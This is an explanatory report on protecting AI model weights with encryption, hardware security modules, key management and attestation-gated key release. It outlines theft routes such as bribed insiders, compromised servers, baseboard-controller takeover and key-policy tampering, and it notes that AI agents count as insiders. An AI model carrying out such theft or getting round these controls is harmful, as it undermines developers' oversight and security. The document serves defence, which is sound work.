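# Encryption and Key Management for AI Model Weights

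## Model weights and the basics of encrypting them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, and the biggest have a trillion or more. The weights and the architecture, a much shorter description of how to combine the numbers, make up the whole model, so anyone who has both, and enough hardware, can run it.

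Developers store weights as files. A company that sells access to a model but keeps its weights private can encrypt those files, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. The company must then decide where to store the key and which people and machines may use it. Ordinary AI software computes on unencrypted numbers, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere before the model can answer a question.

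### Why anyone would steal them

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explained that weights are attractive to steal because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief also needs the architecture, but that is small, many employees know it, and RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing the spread of Meta's language model online in 2023 and a leak that Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

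Model weights may be becoming more valuable to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was written for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. A rival state would have strong reasons to want a copy of such a model.

Model weights are a single digital object that can be encrypted, which helps the defender. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can slip out in a short conversation. Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no point in guarding any particular copy.

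### How big the files are

A model with one trillion parameters (weights) takes up 2 terabytes (TB) in the common 16-bit format, which uses 2 bytes per parameter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a model of this size in October, and Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described Chinese ones in July. The sizes of closed models are mostly secret. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates them from outside, but its method gives only a minimum, which can be far below the true size. It gave 111 billion for a Xiaomi model with one trillion parameters.

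A checkpoint, the copy that a training run saves so that it can resume after a failure, is much larger. Training does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits for speed, but keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight for numerical stability. Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), also keeps two 32-bit running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, adds these up:

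2 bytes (16-bit weights) + 4 (master copy) + 4 + 4 (the two averages) = 14 bytes per parameter

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB, seven times the size of the weights alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio as a minimum. During training, the accelerators also hold 2 bytes of gradients per parameter (*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, 2026), but a checkpoint can omit them.

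Checkpoint contents vary a little. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB (2.0 TB) for a model of 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the software leaves out the 16-bit copy of the weights and rebuilds it from the master weights on loading. At that rate, the trillion-parameter checkpoint would take 12 TB.

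A thief may need to copy far less data than any of these figures, because developers often compress finished models to about 4 bits per weight. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) lists GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, at 414 GiB, or roughly 0.6 bytes per parameter. At that density, the 2 TB model would take up about 0.6 TB. RAND therefore told defenders to assume that a thief will take 4-bit weights, and warned that even part of a model might be dangerous.

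### The path of one copy

Security engineers sort data into three states: *at rest* on a disk, *in transit* on a network, and *in use* while a program works on it in memory. One copy of the weights passes through all three, some of them several times.

A model's weights are first in use in the memory of the training accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips. A large run spreads the model across thousands of them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes how chips within a rack exchange parameters and gradients over one fast network, while racks exchange them over another. It also describes how some developers now train across several sites joined by long fiber links. The parameters and gradients are in transit on all of these connections, and an attacker who taps a link between sites could intercept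 them.

Hardware in clusters of this size fails daily, sometimes hourly, so the run saves checkpoints often. Each machine stages its share of the 14 TB, converts it into files and sends them to storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) found that the share per processor stayed nearly constant as models grew, because larger models ran on more processors. With 1,000 accelerators, each would save about 14 GB. The files usually end up in object storage, a service that holds data as named objects and has two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. The weights are at rest there, and every checkpoint the developer keeps is another complete copy of the model at some stage of training.

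When training ends, the developer extracts the 2 TB of weights needed to run the model and also stores those. To run the model, a server fetches the weights over the network (in transit) and often keeps them on a local solid-state drive (at rest again) to avoid downloading them again after a restart. It then reads them into host memory, the server's ordinary memory, and copies them to the accelerators. Engineers usually count the weights as in use once they reach host memory, even though computation on them has not yet started.

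The weights follow this path to every server that runs the model, and there are also stray copies. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' laptops and predicts that this will become less common. Encrypting disks and network links protects the weights along much of the path, but not in the two kinds of memory, where they are normally unencrypted.

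### The tools

**Symmetric encryption** uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, is fast enough to encrypt terabytes, so engineers use it for the weight files, with a key called the data key. **Public-key encryption** uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is far slower, so engineers use it only for small jobs, such as encrypting a data key to send to a server. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible.

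Plain encryption hides the weights but does not reveal tampering. **Authenticated encryption** adds a short tag, computed from the key and the encrypted data, and decryption fails if anyone has changed the data or the tag. The usual form, AES-GCM, needs a different number, called a nonce, for each encryption under the same key. Repeating a nonce can expose data and let an attacker forge tags, which matters for systems that write thousands of checkpoint files at a time.

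Encrypting 2 TB of model weights with a 256-bit key reduces the secret that must be guarded to 32 bytes. This makes the secret easier to protect, but an attacker who already has the encrypted files needs only the key, which is small enough to leak quickly. One of RAND's suggested interfaces lets researchers take out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 2 TB would take more than five centuries to leak, while the key would take less than a second.

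Keys therefore need careful protection. A **hardware security module** (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them without revealing them. It is much too slow to process the weights, so it instead encrypts the data key under another key. A **key management service** (KMS) is software, usually backed by HSMs, that controls which account may use which key and logs each use.

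Two further tools help protect weights in use. A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, set up so that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read its memory. Running a workload inside one is called confidential computing. **Attestation** is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which chip, firmware and software are running. A key service can check this statement before handing over a data key.

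### Who the attackers are

How much any of this is worth depends on who is trying to get in.

An *outside intruder* starts with no access and works through the network, using software flaws or stolen passwords. Encrypted storage prevents an intruder who gets the files but not the keys from reading the weights, but it doesn't protect against one who has taken over an account with permission to decrypt them.

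An *insider* already has such an account. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation was to make any real progress towards obtaining the weights from an average technology company with only basic security. They put the chance at 60 to 80 percent for a capable criminal group that bribes or persuades an employee. The employee doesn't have to know who is asking, since a spy can pose as a transparency campaigner or a firm with a product to test. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents working inside the company now count as insiders.

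The *cloud operator* owns the machines on which many developers train and serve their models. Its administrators control the host software and sometimes the key service too. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma", in which the model's owner fears for the weights, the users fear for their data, and the operator fears malicious code from both.

A *person with physical access*, such as a technician or a burglar, can pull out a drive or attach a probe to a running machine. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen drive well but does little against a probe.

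A *state* can do all of the above at once, over years, using flaws that nobody else has found. It may still choose not to attack the encryption. RAND's experts gave state operations a better than 80 percent chance of making progress through an additional, less secure copy of the data, compared with 40 to 60 percent through flaws in the encryption or authentication of an access-control system. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about states, but they are still a good reason to count the copies of the weights before choosing a cipher.

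### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level for each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Scale of the operation | What RAND asks of encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
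| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a key management system and usable only after authentication; no readable weights on public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Weights and keys on dedicated machines; access only through interfaces that resist copying; several people to approve each full copy |
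| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing when available, with the key created and kept inside the TEE and only audited, signed code running there |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside HSM-like devices that cannot output them; no way to recover a lost key |

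The cipher barely changes across RAND's security levels. Key length doubles once, at SL2, and the levels above that place tighter limits on who can access the key and where decryption may happen. At the highest level there is no way to recover a lost key, so a developer that loses the key to its only copy of the model also loses the model.

RAND offered the levels as a guide, not a standard, and was less confident in the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow a top-priority state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024 and noted that the versions for graphics processors did not protect against physical attack. RAND considered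 SL5 out of reach at the time. The hardware requirement for SL5 mistakenly cites "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices, which has only four levels.

### Four views of where the key belongs

Some engineers would keep the most important keys in HSMs and govern every decryption with strict access rules and logs. Advocates of confidential computing would release the data key only to a machine that has proved, through hardware attestation, what it is running. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's commercial chips inadequate against state-level threats. They want facilities cut off from outside networks and accelerators that hold their own keys, so that weights are decrypted only inside the accelerators. A fourth group, mostly cryptographers, would compute on the encrypted weights without decrypting them.

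## The case for keys held in hardware security modules

The most established of the four approaches treats model weights like any other valuable data. The developer encrypts every stored copy, keeps the top-level keys in HSMs, sets rules for who may use each key, and logs every use. Banks have protected payment systems this way for decades. Cloud providers sell all the parts, so a developer can adopt the approach without waiting for new hardware.

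### Official guidance

The clearest endorsement is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organizations to encrypt weights at rest, store the keys in an HSM and decrypt only on demand. It also recommends archiving an encrypted copy of each release and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and keeping the keys in a separate vault or HSM so that no single location gives access to both the encrypted model and its keys. Only a few privileged users should be able to reach the weights, and none should be able to act alone.

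The agencies wrote the guidance for organizations that run models built by others, and NSA (2024) named defense companies and owners of national security systems as the intended readers. A laboratory training its own model has a harder job, because it writes new checkpoints all day and its researchers need to work with them. The guidance also lists an HSM as one possible place to store the weights themselves, which makes little sense if taken literally, because ordinary HSMs have room for keys but not for 2 TB of data.

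RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each phase of a model's life, recommends encrypting deployed models at rest and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and limiting access by role. It recommends "hardware-based encryption" for stored weights but doesn't specify an HSM, so a self-encrypting drive might be enough.

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson recommends a hardware root of trust, an unalterable component that checks software before it runs and protects cryptographic keys. It also recommends recording who accessed which version of a model, and adopting *zero trust*, which means checking every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already on the network. But it gives no instructions for HSMs or key management, and it acknowledges that AI data centers lack established security standards. A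 developer who wants detailed rules must therefore turn to general cryptographic standards, which NIST wrote for federal agencies.

### What an HSM does

An HSM is usually a card or a box in a rack. It generates keys and carries out commands such as "decrypt these bytes with key 12", returning only the result. Yandex Cloud's *Symmetric encryption in KMS* describes a typical cloud version, in which the HSM creates keys from its own source of randomness and the key material never leaves the service in readable form. An intruder who takes over a server with access to the HSM can use the keys while that access lasts but cannot copy them.

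Engineers call such keys *non-exportable*, although most HSMs can export a key in encrypted form to another HSM, for backup.

The casing protects the keys from someone who has the device on a workbench. Sensors detect an attempt to open it, and the HSM then erases its keys. Buyers compare devices by their level under FIPS 140-3, which NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) set out. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a consultancy's guide, summarizes the lower levels:

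- **Level 1** requires production-grade components and at least one approved algorithm.
- **Level 2** adds evidence of tampering, such as a seal that breaks, and requires operators to log in under a role.
- **Level 3** requires the device to identify each operator individually, and to detect tampering and respond to it.

Utimaco (2021), an HSM manufacturer, summarizes Level 4 in terms that appear to describe FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. Under that version, Level 3 devices had to detect tampering with covers and doors, while Level 4 devices had to detect tampering anywhere on the enclosure, including drilling through a side wall. Level 4 also covered environmental failures, such as abnormal voltage or temperature, which attackers can use to make a chip misbehave.

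ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the latest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, specifies the same cryptographic techniques at all four security levels, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption. The main addition in FIPS 140-3 concerned non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from a device's power consumption. NIST warned that meeting the standard is not enough to make a device secure, and left the operator responsible for deciding whether the protection is sufficient.

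The older certificates are also expiring. The US-Canadian validation program, CMVP, set September 21, 2026 as the last day federal agencies could accept FIPS 140-2 devices for new systems.

### Why the HSM encrypts keys and not weights

An HSM could in principle encrypt the weights directly, but it would take far too long. AWS's *encrypt*, the documentation for Amazon's key service, gives a maximum of 4,096 bytes per request. At that size, 2 TB of weights would need 488 million requests. AWS's *Request quotas* lists the default number of symmetric operations allowed per second. It ranges from 10,000 to 100,000 depending on the region, and falls to 1,800 for keys that customers hold in their own cluster of HSMs. These limits imply the following times:

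| Requests per second | Data per second | 2 TB of weights | 14 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (three regions) | 410 MB | 1.4 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 10,000 (most regions) | 41 MB | 14 hours | 4 days |
| 1,800 (customer's own HSM cluster) | 7.4 MB | 3.1 days | 22 days |

These are service limits rather than measurements of a single device, and AWS will raise the first two on request. But 22 days per checkpoint is too slow for a training run that saves several a day, and other applications in the same account share the quota. An ordinary server processor can encrypt gigabytes per second, so engineers encrypt the weights on the server and use the HSM only for keys.

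### Envelope encryption of a 2 TB file

The usual method, *envelope encryption*, uses three layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, a wrapping key encrypts ("wraps") the data key, and a root key encrypts the wrapping key. For a finished model, it works like this:

1. An administrator creates a root key inside the HSM, and a wrapping key for this model. The HSM encrypts the wrapping key under the root key. The administrator also sets a policy that lets one account create data keys and lets the servers that will run the model unwrap them.
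2. The machine with the finished weights asks the KMS for a data key. The HSM generates 32 random bytes and returns two copies, one readable and one wrapped.
3. The machine divides the 2 TB file into chunks and encrypts each with the readable data key.
4. It stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted chunks, then erases the readable copy from its memory.
5. Later, a server that needs the model downloads the encrypted file and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS.
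6. The KMS checks the policy and logs the request. The HSM decrypts the wrapping key with the root key, uses it to decrypt the data key, and returns the data key over an encrypted connection.
7. The server decrypts the chunks and erases the data key.

Storing the wrapped key beside the data is safe because nobody can unwrap it without the HSM, and convenient because it keeps the two together. *What Is the Maximum Length of a Data Key Generated by KMS?* gives 2,296 bytes as the maximum size of a wrapped key in Huawei Cloud's service.

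The root key is used for very little in this scheme, so the developer can guard it closely. The middle layer separates permissions. For example, if research checkpoints and released models have different wrapping keys, permission to open the checkpoints does not give an account access to the released models.

The number of data keys affects how fast a fleet can start. If 1,000 servers load the model at once and each needs one data key, the KMS receives 1,000 requests, which even the lowest AWS rate limit allows in under a second. If every 64 MiB chunk had its own data key, the same servers would send about 30 million requests, which would take five minutes at the highest limit and 4.6 hours at the lowest.

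A developer could create this problem by accident by storing every chunk as a separate object. AWS explains that when a customer chooses KMS encryption for Amazon's object storage, the storage service makes a key request for each object that a user uploads or downloads. AWS suggests caching and reusing data keys to reduce the number of requests, but this also leaves readable keys in a server's memory for longer.

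### The limits of AES-GCM

The file needs to be in chunks because AES-GCM cannot encrypt 2 TB in one operation. It works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it encrypts a 12-byte nonce followed by a 4-byte counter, and combines the result with the data. The 4-byte counter has 2³² possible values, two of which are unavailable for data, so the longest possible message is:

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

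The maximum length of a GCM message is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The NIST standard for GCM, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), gives the same limit in bits. At that length, the 2 TB file would need 30 messages.

Engineers choose much smaller chunks in practice. A program should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so it has to hold a whole chunk in memory first, and smaller chunks make it easier to share the work among many processors. With chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes):

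2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 = 29,802.3, so 29,803 chunks

Each chunk needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag:

29,803 × 28 bytes = 834,484 bytes

Authenticated encryption therefore adds less than 1 MB to a 2 TB file.

Shorter chunks also make forgery harder. Dworkin describes an attack whose chance of success is about *n* / 2ᵗ, where *n* is the number of blocks in the message and *t* is the tag length in bits. A 64 MiB chunk has about 2²² blocks, so with a 128-bit tag the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁶. For a 64 GiB message, it is about 1 in 2⁹⁶. That is still negligible, but Dworkin advises against combining GCM with short tags or very long messages.

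If a program picks its nonces at random, one key can safely encrypt only a limited number of chunks, because the program will eventually pick the same nonce twice. For *q* random 96-bit nonces, the chance of a repeat is roughly *q*² / 2⁹⁷. Dworkin requires this chance to be at most 1 in 2³² and therefore allows at most 2³² encryptions (about 4.3 billion) under one key.

One copy of the weights comes nowhere near this limit, but a long training run that uses a single key might. How soon depends on the size of the chunks:

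| Chunk size | Chunks in a 14 TB checkpoint | Full checkpoints per key |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | 208,617 | 20,587 |
| 1 MiB | 13.4 million | 321 |
| 4 KiB | 3.4 billion | 1 |

A run that saved a checkpoint every ten minutes in 1 MiB chunks would reach the limit in just over two days. Preuß Mattsson calculated in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that GCM with random nonces gives less than 128 bits of security when one key encrypts many messages, which is another reason to change keys often.

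**Repeated nonces.** GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of pseudorandom bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two chunks share both, an attacker can combine the encrypted chunks to cancel out the stream and see exactly which bits differ between the originals. If the chunks are the same part of two successive checkpoints, this would show how training changed the weights. The attacker can probably also work out the secret value used to compute the tags, and then forge a valid tag for any chunk. If they already know a chunk's original contents, they could replace it with weights of their choice. Günther (2026) notes in *AEAD Limits* that a related method, AES-GCM-SIV, tolerates a limited number of repeats, whereas ordinary GCM tolerates none.

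A program can avoid repeating a nonce by chance if it uses a counter. Dworkin suggests a 32-bit number that identifies the device, followed by a 64-bit counter that increases with each encryption, and exempts such nonces from the 2³² limit. In a training cluster, however, machines fail daily and resume from a checkpoint, and a machine that restores an old counter value from the checkpoint will repeat nonces. Dworkin requires encryption devices to prevent this after a loss of power, for example by always saving a counter value ahead of the one in use. A simpler solution is to use a new data key for every checkpoint, including every retry of a failed save.

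NIST is revising the standard, partly because of the 2³² limit. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had called the limit a significant problem, since busy applications may have to change keys often. NIST considered two remedies: a wider version of GCM with 256-bit blocks, and an approved way to derive a fresh key from a longer nonce. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed specifying the wider version, with a 192-bit nonce and a possible limit of 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key. It also confirmed that the revised GCM will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. NIST had not yet written a draft when it issued that call in June, so the 2007 limits still apply.

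### Stopping swapped chunks and outdated checkpoints

A valid tag proves that someone with the key encrypted a chunk and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the chunk is in the right place. If an attacker with write access to storage swapped chunks 7 and 8, along with their nonces and tags, both would decrypt correctly and the model would load with part of its weights in the wrong order.

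GCM can prevent this with *additional authenticated data*, which it includes in the tag calculation but does not encrypt. For each chunk, the developer could include the model's name, the checkpoint number, the chunk number and the total number of chunks. When the loader reaches position 7, it supplies "chunk 7 of 29,803" as the expected data. A tag made for chunk 8 does not match, so decryption fails. The total guards against a shortened file, and the checkpoint number stops an attacker from inserting a chunk from an earlier checkpoint, even if both checkpoints use the same key.

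Replacing the whole file with an old checkpoint is harder to detect. An attacker might do this to bring back a version from before the model's safety training. Every chunk in that file is genuine and consistent with the others, so a loader that reads the checkpoint number from the file will accept it. The loader has to get the expected checkpoint number from somewhere the attacker cannot write to, such as a signed release record. The separately stored hashes that the NSA and its partners recommend would also work.

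The same technique can protect the wrapped key. AWS lets a program attach a set of labels, called an *encryption context*, to an encryption request. The program must supply exactly the same labels to decrypt. If the developer wraps a data key with the label "checkpoint 5,000", a server that requests checkpoint 5,100 cannot unwrap that key by mistake.

### One key per checkpoint or a shared key

A developer can use one data key for a whole training run or a new one for each checkpoint. New keys are usually better because they prevent repeated nonces. They also let the developer see from the log of unwrapping requests which checkpoint each account opened, and destroy one checkpoint without affecting the rest.

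Giving each checkpoint its own data key only partly limits the damage from a leaked key. A thief who gets one data key can read only the checkpoint it encrypts, but late checkpoints of the same run are nearly identical. A key to one from the last day of training therefore gives the thief more or less the finished model. Separate data keys also don't help against someone who can use the wrapping key, because it decrypts all of them.

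Separate data keys add little overhead, since the KMS does not store them. A run that saved every ten minutes for 100 days would produce 14,400 checkpoints, each with a small wrapped key stored beside it. Separate wrapping keys add more overhead because the KMS has to store and manage each one. AWS allows up to 100,000 customer-managed keys per region, which is enough for one per checkpoint but not for one per file if each checkpoint has 1,000 files. Most developers would do better with one wrapping key per model or project and one data key per checkpoint.

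### Rotating and destroying keys

Organizations replace keys regularly to limit how much data any one key can expose. With envelope encryption, they can replace a wrapping key without re-encrypting the weights. The HSM unwraps each data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with the new one. For 14,400 checkpoints, this takes 14,400 requests, or less than two seconds at AWS's limit of 10,000 requests per second. Re-encrypting all the checkpoints would mean processing 202 petabytes.

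On AWS, data encrypted before an automatic key rotation can still be decrypted afterwards, as Educative's *How to use AWS KMS to encrypt data outside of AWS* explains. This is convenient, but a thief with an old wrapped key and permission to use the KMS can still unwrap that key.

Re-wrapping also doesn't protect against a stolen data key, because the same key still decrypts the weights. The developer has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete every copy encrypted with the old one. Neither measure helps if the thief already has a copy of the encrypted file.

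A developer can make every encrypted copy of a checkpoint unreadable at once by destroying the only key. Deleting every copy of a 14 TB checkpoint from storage, caches and backups is slower, and it is easy to miss one. The NSA and its partners recommend deleting keys irretrievably at the end of any process that exposes them.

This conflicts with another of the agencies' recommendations, which is to keep backups that nobody can change or delete. If such a backup includes wrapped data keys, the developer cannot erase them, and anyone with access to the wrapping key can still open the backup. The developer then has to destroy the wrapping key, which also makes everything else under it unreadable. Data that may need to be destroyed separately should therefore have its own wrapping key from the start. Destroying keys also has no effect on weights that someone has already decrypted, such as a copy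 on a researcher's laptop.

Because deleting a key by mistake can be so damaging, key services offer less drastic options. aws-elixir's *AWS.KMS*, the documentation for a software library that works with AWS, lists commands to disable a key and enable it again. AWS also schedules deletions for later and lets customers cancel them. A developer who suspects a theft can disable the wrapping key immediately, investigate, and then decide whether to destroy it.

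### Backing up the root key

The root key needs a backup because HSMs fail like any other hardware. They can also erase their keys when they detect tampering, so a rough delivery or an overheated room could trigger a false alarm that destroys the root key. Stricter tamper protection makes this more likely.

The usual solution is to keep the same root key in several HSMs at different sites. One HSM encrypts the key so that only another approved HSM can decrypt it, and the readable key never appears outside either device. Some organizations also keep an offline copy, often split among several people so that no single person can reconstruct it. An attacker could steal the key from any backup, so each one needs protection as strong as the original's, including physical security.

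If every copy of the root key is lost, nobody can unwrap the wrapping keys, and every file that depends on them becomes unreadable. The only usable copies of the model may then be the decrypted ones on servers still running it. The developer could try to save the weights from one of those servers, but good security measures may prevent that, and a restart would erase the decrypted copy. Otherwise the developer would have to train the model again at full cost and lose months. A developer should therefore test its backups by restoring a key to a spare HSM and decrypting a real checkpoint with it.

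At SL5, RAND accepts the risk of permanent loss, which makes sense if having the model stolen would be worse than losing it. Most companies would probably not take that risk.

If the key service fails temporarily, servers that already have the weights in memory keep running, but a server that restarts cannot load the model until the service is working again. In a large cluster, where machines restart every day, even a short outage could reduce capacity.

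### What the developer gains

Anyone who obtains an unencrypted copy of the weights can read them, whether it came from a lost drive, a forgotten backup or a storage account with the wrong permissions, and the developer may never learn of the theft. If the weights are encrypted and the key is held in an HSM, that person also needs authorization to use the key. Each use requires a request to a service that can refuse it and that records it either way.

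The best argument for keeping keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) is that it addresses the theft of a less secure copy, which RAND's experts considered one of the most likely ways for a state to steal weights. Developers find it hard to keep track of every copy, but if all of them are encrypted, a poorly protected one is much less of a problem. The developer can then concentrate on guarding a few HSMs and the accounts authorized to use them.

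The log is also easier to monitor than ordinary storage records. Loading a model produces one key request but tens of thousands of storage requests for individual chunks. If 1,000 servers normally make 1,000 key requests during an update, a request from an unfamiliar account or at an unusual time should stand out.

The log records when the KMS releases a data key, but not what happens to the key afterwards. A server can copy the 32-byte key after a single legitimate request, and anyone who gets that copy can decrypt the file on another machine without contacting the KMS again. The HSM never reveals the root key, but it has to release the data key so that the server can decrypt the file.

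### Who can still get the weights

The main weakness of the approach is that anyone who controls an authorized server can obtain the weights. The KMS checks which account is making a request, but it does not normally check what software is running on the server or who controls it. An intruder who has taken over the server can make the same request as the legitimate program, and the KMS will approve it. The intruder could also wait for the legitimate program to load the model and then copy the decrypted weights from memory.

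Guo and Tomlinson describe the threat from the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators manage a server remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts and install new firmware. An intruder who takes control of it could gain control of an authorized server without breaking into the operating system, while the login system and the HSM continue to work as intended.

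A person who can change the key policy may not need to attack a server. On AWS, for example, an administrator with the right permissions could change the policy to give another account access to a wrapping key, decrypt a model, and restore the old policy. The log would show these steps, but the weights might be gone before anyone read it. An administrator who could also alter the logs might erase that evidence. A zero-trust design cannot prevent theft of the model if the compromised component decides who may use the keys, although Guo and Tomlinson write that such a design prevents theft even if one component is compromised.

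Developers can reduce both risks by authorizing fewer servers, giving control of keys and logs to different people, setting alarms for policy changes, and requiring a second person to approve those changes. A more expensive HSM would not help much, because FIPS 140-3 certifies the device, not the policy a customer sets for it. Even a Level 4 HSM will release a data key to a compromised server if the policy lists that server's account.

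## The case for releasing keys only to verified hardware

If a key service checks only which account sent a request, an intruder who takes over an authorized server gets the data key. Supporters of confidential computing therefore argue that the service should also require evidence from the hardware itself that an approved program is running on approved hardware. The developer keeps the HSM, the wrapping keys and the envelope encryption, and adds attestation as a condition for unwrapping a data key.

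### The main supporters

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contains an early version of the argument. A certificate authority can keep its root key offline, and a cryptocurrency owner can do the same with a wallet, but a model must be online to be useful. Its weights are stored on servers that answer requests from the public and on research clusters that staff use every day.

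OpenAI proposed six measures and listed trusted computing for accelerators first. The others were network isolation, data center security, audits, AI for cyber defense, and further research. OpenAI wanted graphics processors (GPUs) that could prove they were genuine and unmodified. Weights would stay encrypted until a server loaded them onto the GPU. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips. OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" and thought its success far from certain. It expected the technology to have flaws, as the versions for ordinary processors had.

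The most detailed public design is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It covers inference (running a finished model) but not training.

NVIDIA, the third main supporter, publishes step-by-step designs for its own accelerators. It sells the hardware this approach requires, so its documents are better evidence of how the products work than of how well they resist attack.

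### From launch to decryption

The developer first builds the program that will load and run the model, then calculates the program's *measurement* (a set of hashes of the program and the software beneath it) and adds it to the key policy. The developer also encrypts the weights and stores them with their wrapped data key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the core of the exchange that follows, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a challenge and some further checks. Together they work like this:

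1. The operator starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware measures the program, the firmware and the operating system. If an intruder has altered any of them, the hashes will not match the approved ones.
2. The KMS sends the program a random number that it has never used before. The attestation must include this number, so an attacker cannot record a genuine attestation and replay it later.
3. Inside the TEE, the program creates an *ephemeral* key pair, which it uses for this exchange only. The private key stays in protected memory, so the host cannot copy it.
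4. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement, the random number and the public key. The host relays all of the program's network traffic and might try to substitute a public key of its own, but that would invalidate the signature.
5. The KMS checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the measurement against its policy. It also rejects revoked certificates, unexpected firmware and disabled security features. These checks exclude software that imitates a TEE, genuine chips with known flaws, and unapproved programs.
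6. The program sends the wrapped data key, and the HSM unwraps it. The wrapping key stays in the HSM, so a flaw in the program cannot expose the key that protects other models.
7. The KMS encrypts the data key with the public key from the attestation and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot read it.
8. The program decrypts the data key, and then the weights, in protected memory. An administrator who copies the host's memory gets only encrypted data.

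A stolen login is much less useful to an intruder under this scheme. The intruder could use a server's account to request the key for a tool that copies the weights, but the KMS would reject the request because the tool would have the wrong measurement. An intruder who controls the whole host can start the approved program but cannot read its memory.

*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an explanation by the vendor Confidential AI, describes how programs usually obtain keys under Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to assign programs to servers. A program presents an account that represents its identity, and the key service relies on Kubernetes to have assigned that account correctly. Anyone who controls Kubernetes could therefore give the identity to their own program. With attestation, the chip provides the evidence instead.

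In NIST's draft *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll describe a small demonstration in which they ran an encrypted model on sample health data in a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. Intel's verification service checked the attestation and issued a signed token. A key broker compared the token with its own policy, then requested the key from a KMS that applied a separate policy, so a mistake in one policy would not be enough to release the key. For convenience, the researchers kept passwords in an unencrypted file and skipped checking the key broker's certificate, so the setup is not suitable for production without changes.

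If the cloud operator verifies the attestations from its own machines, the developer still has to trust the operator. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for confidential workloads, could use Intel's verifier instead. Those customers then have to trust Intel, which also makes some of the processors its verifier checks.

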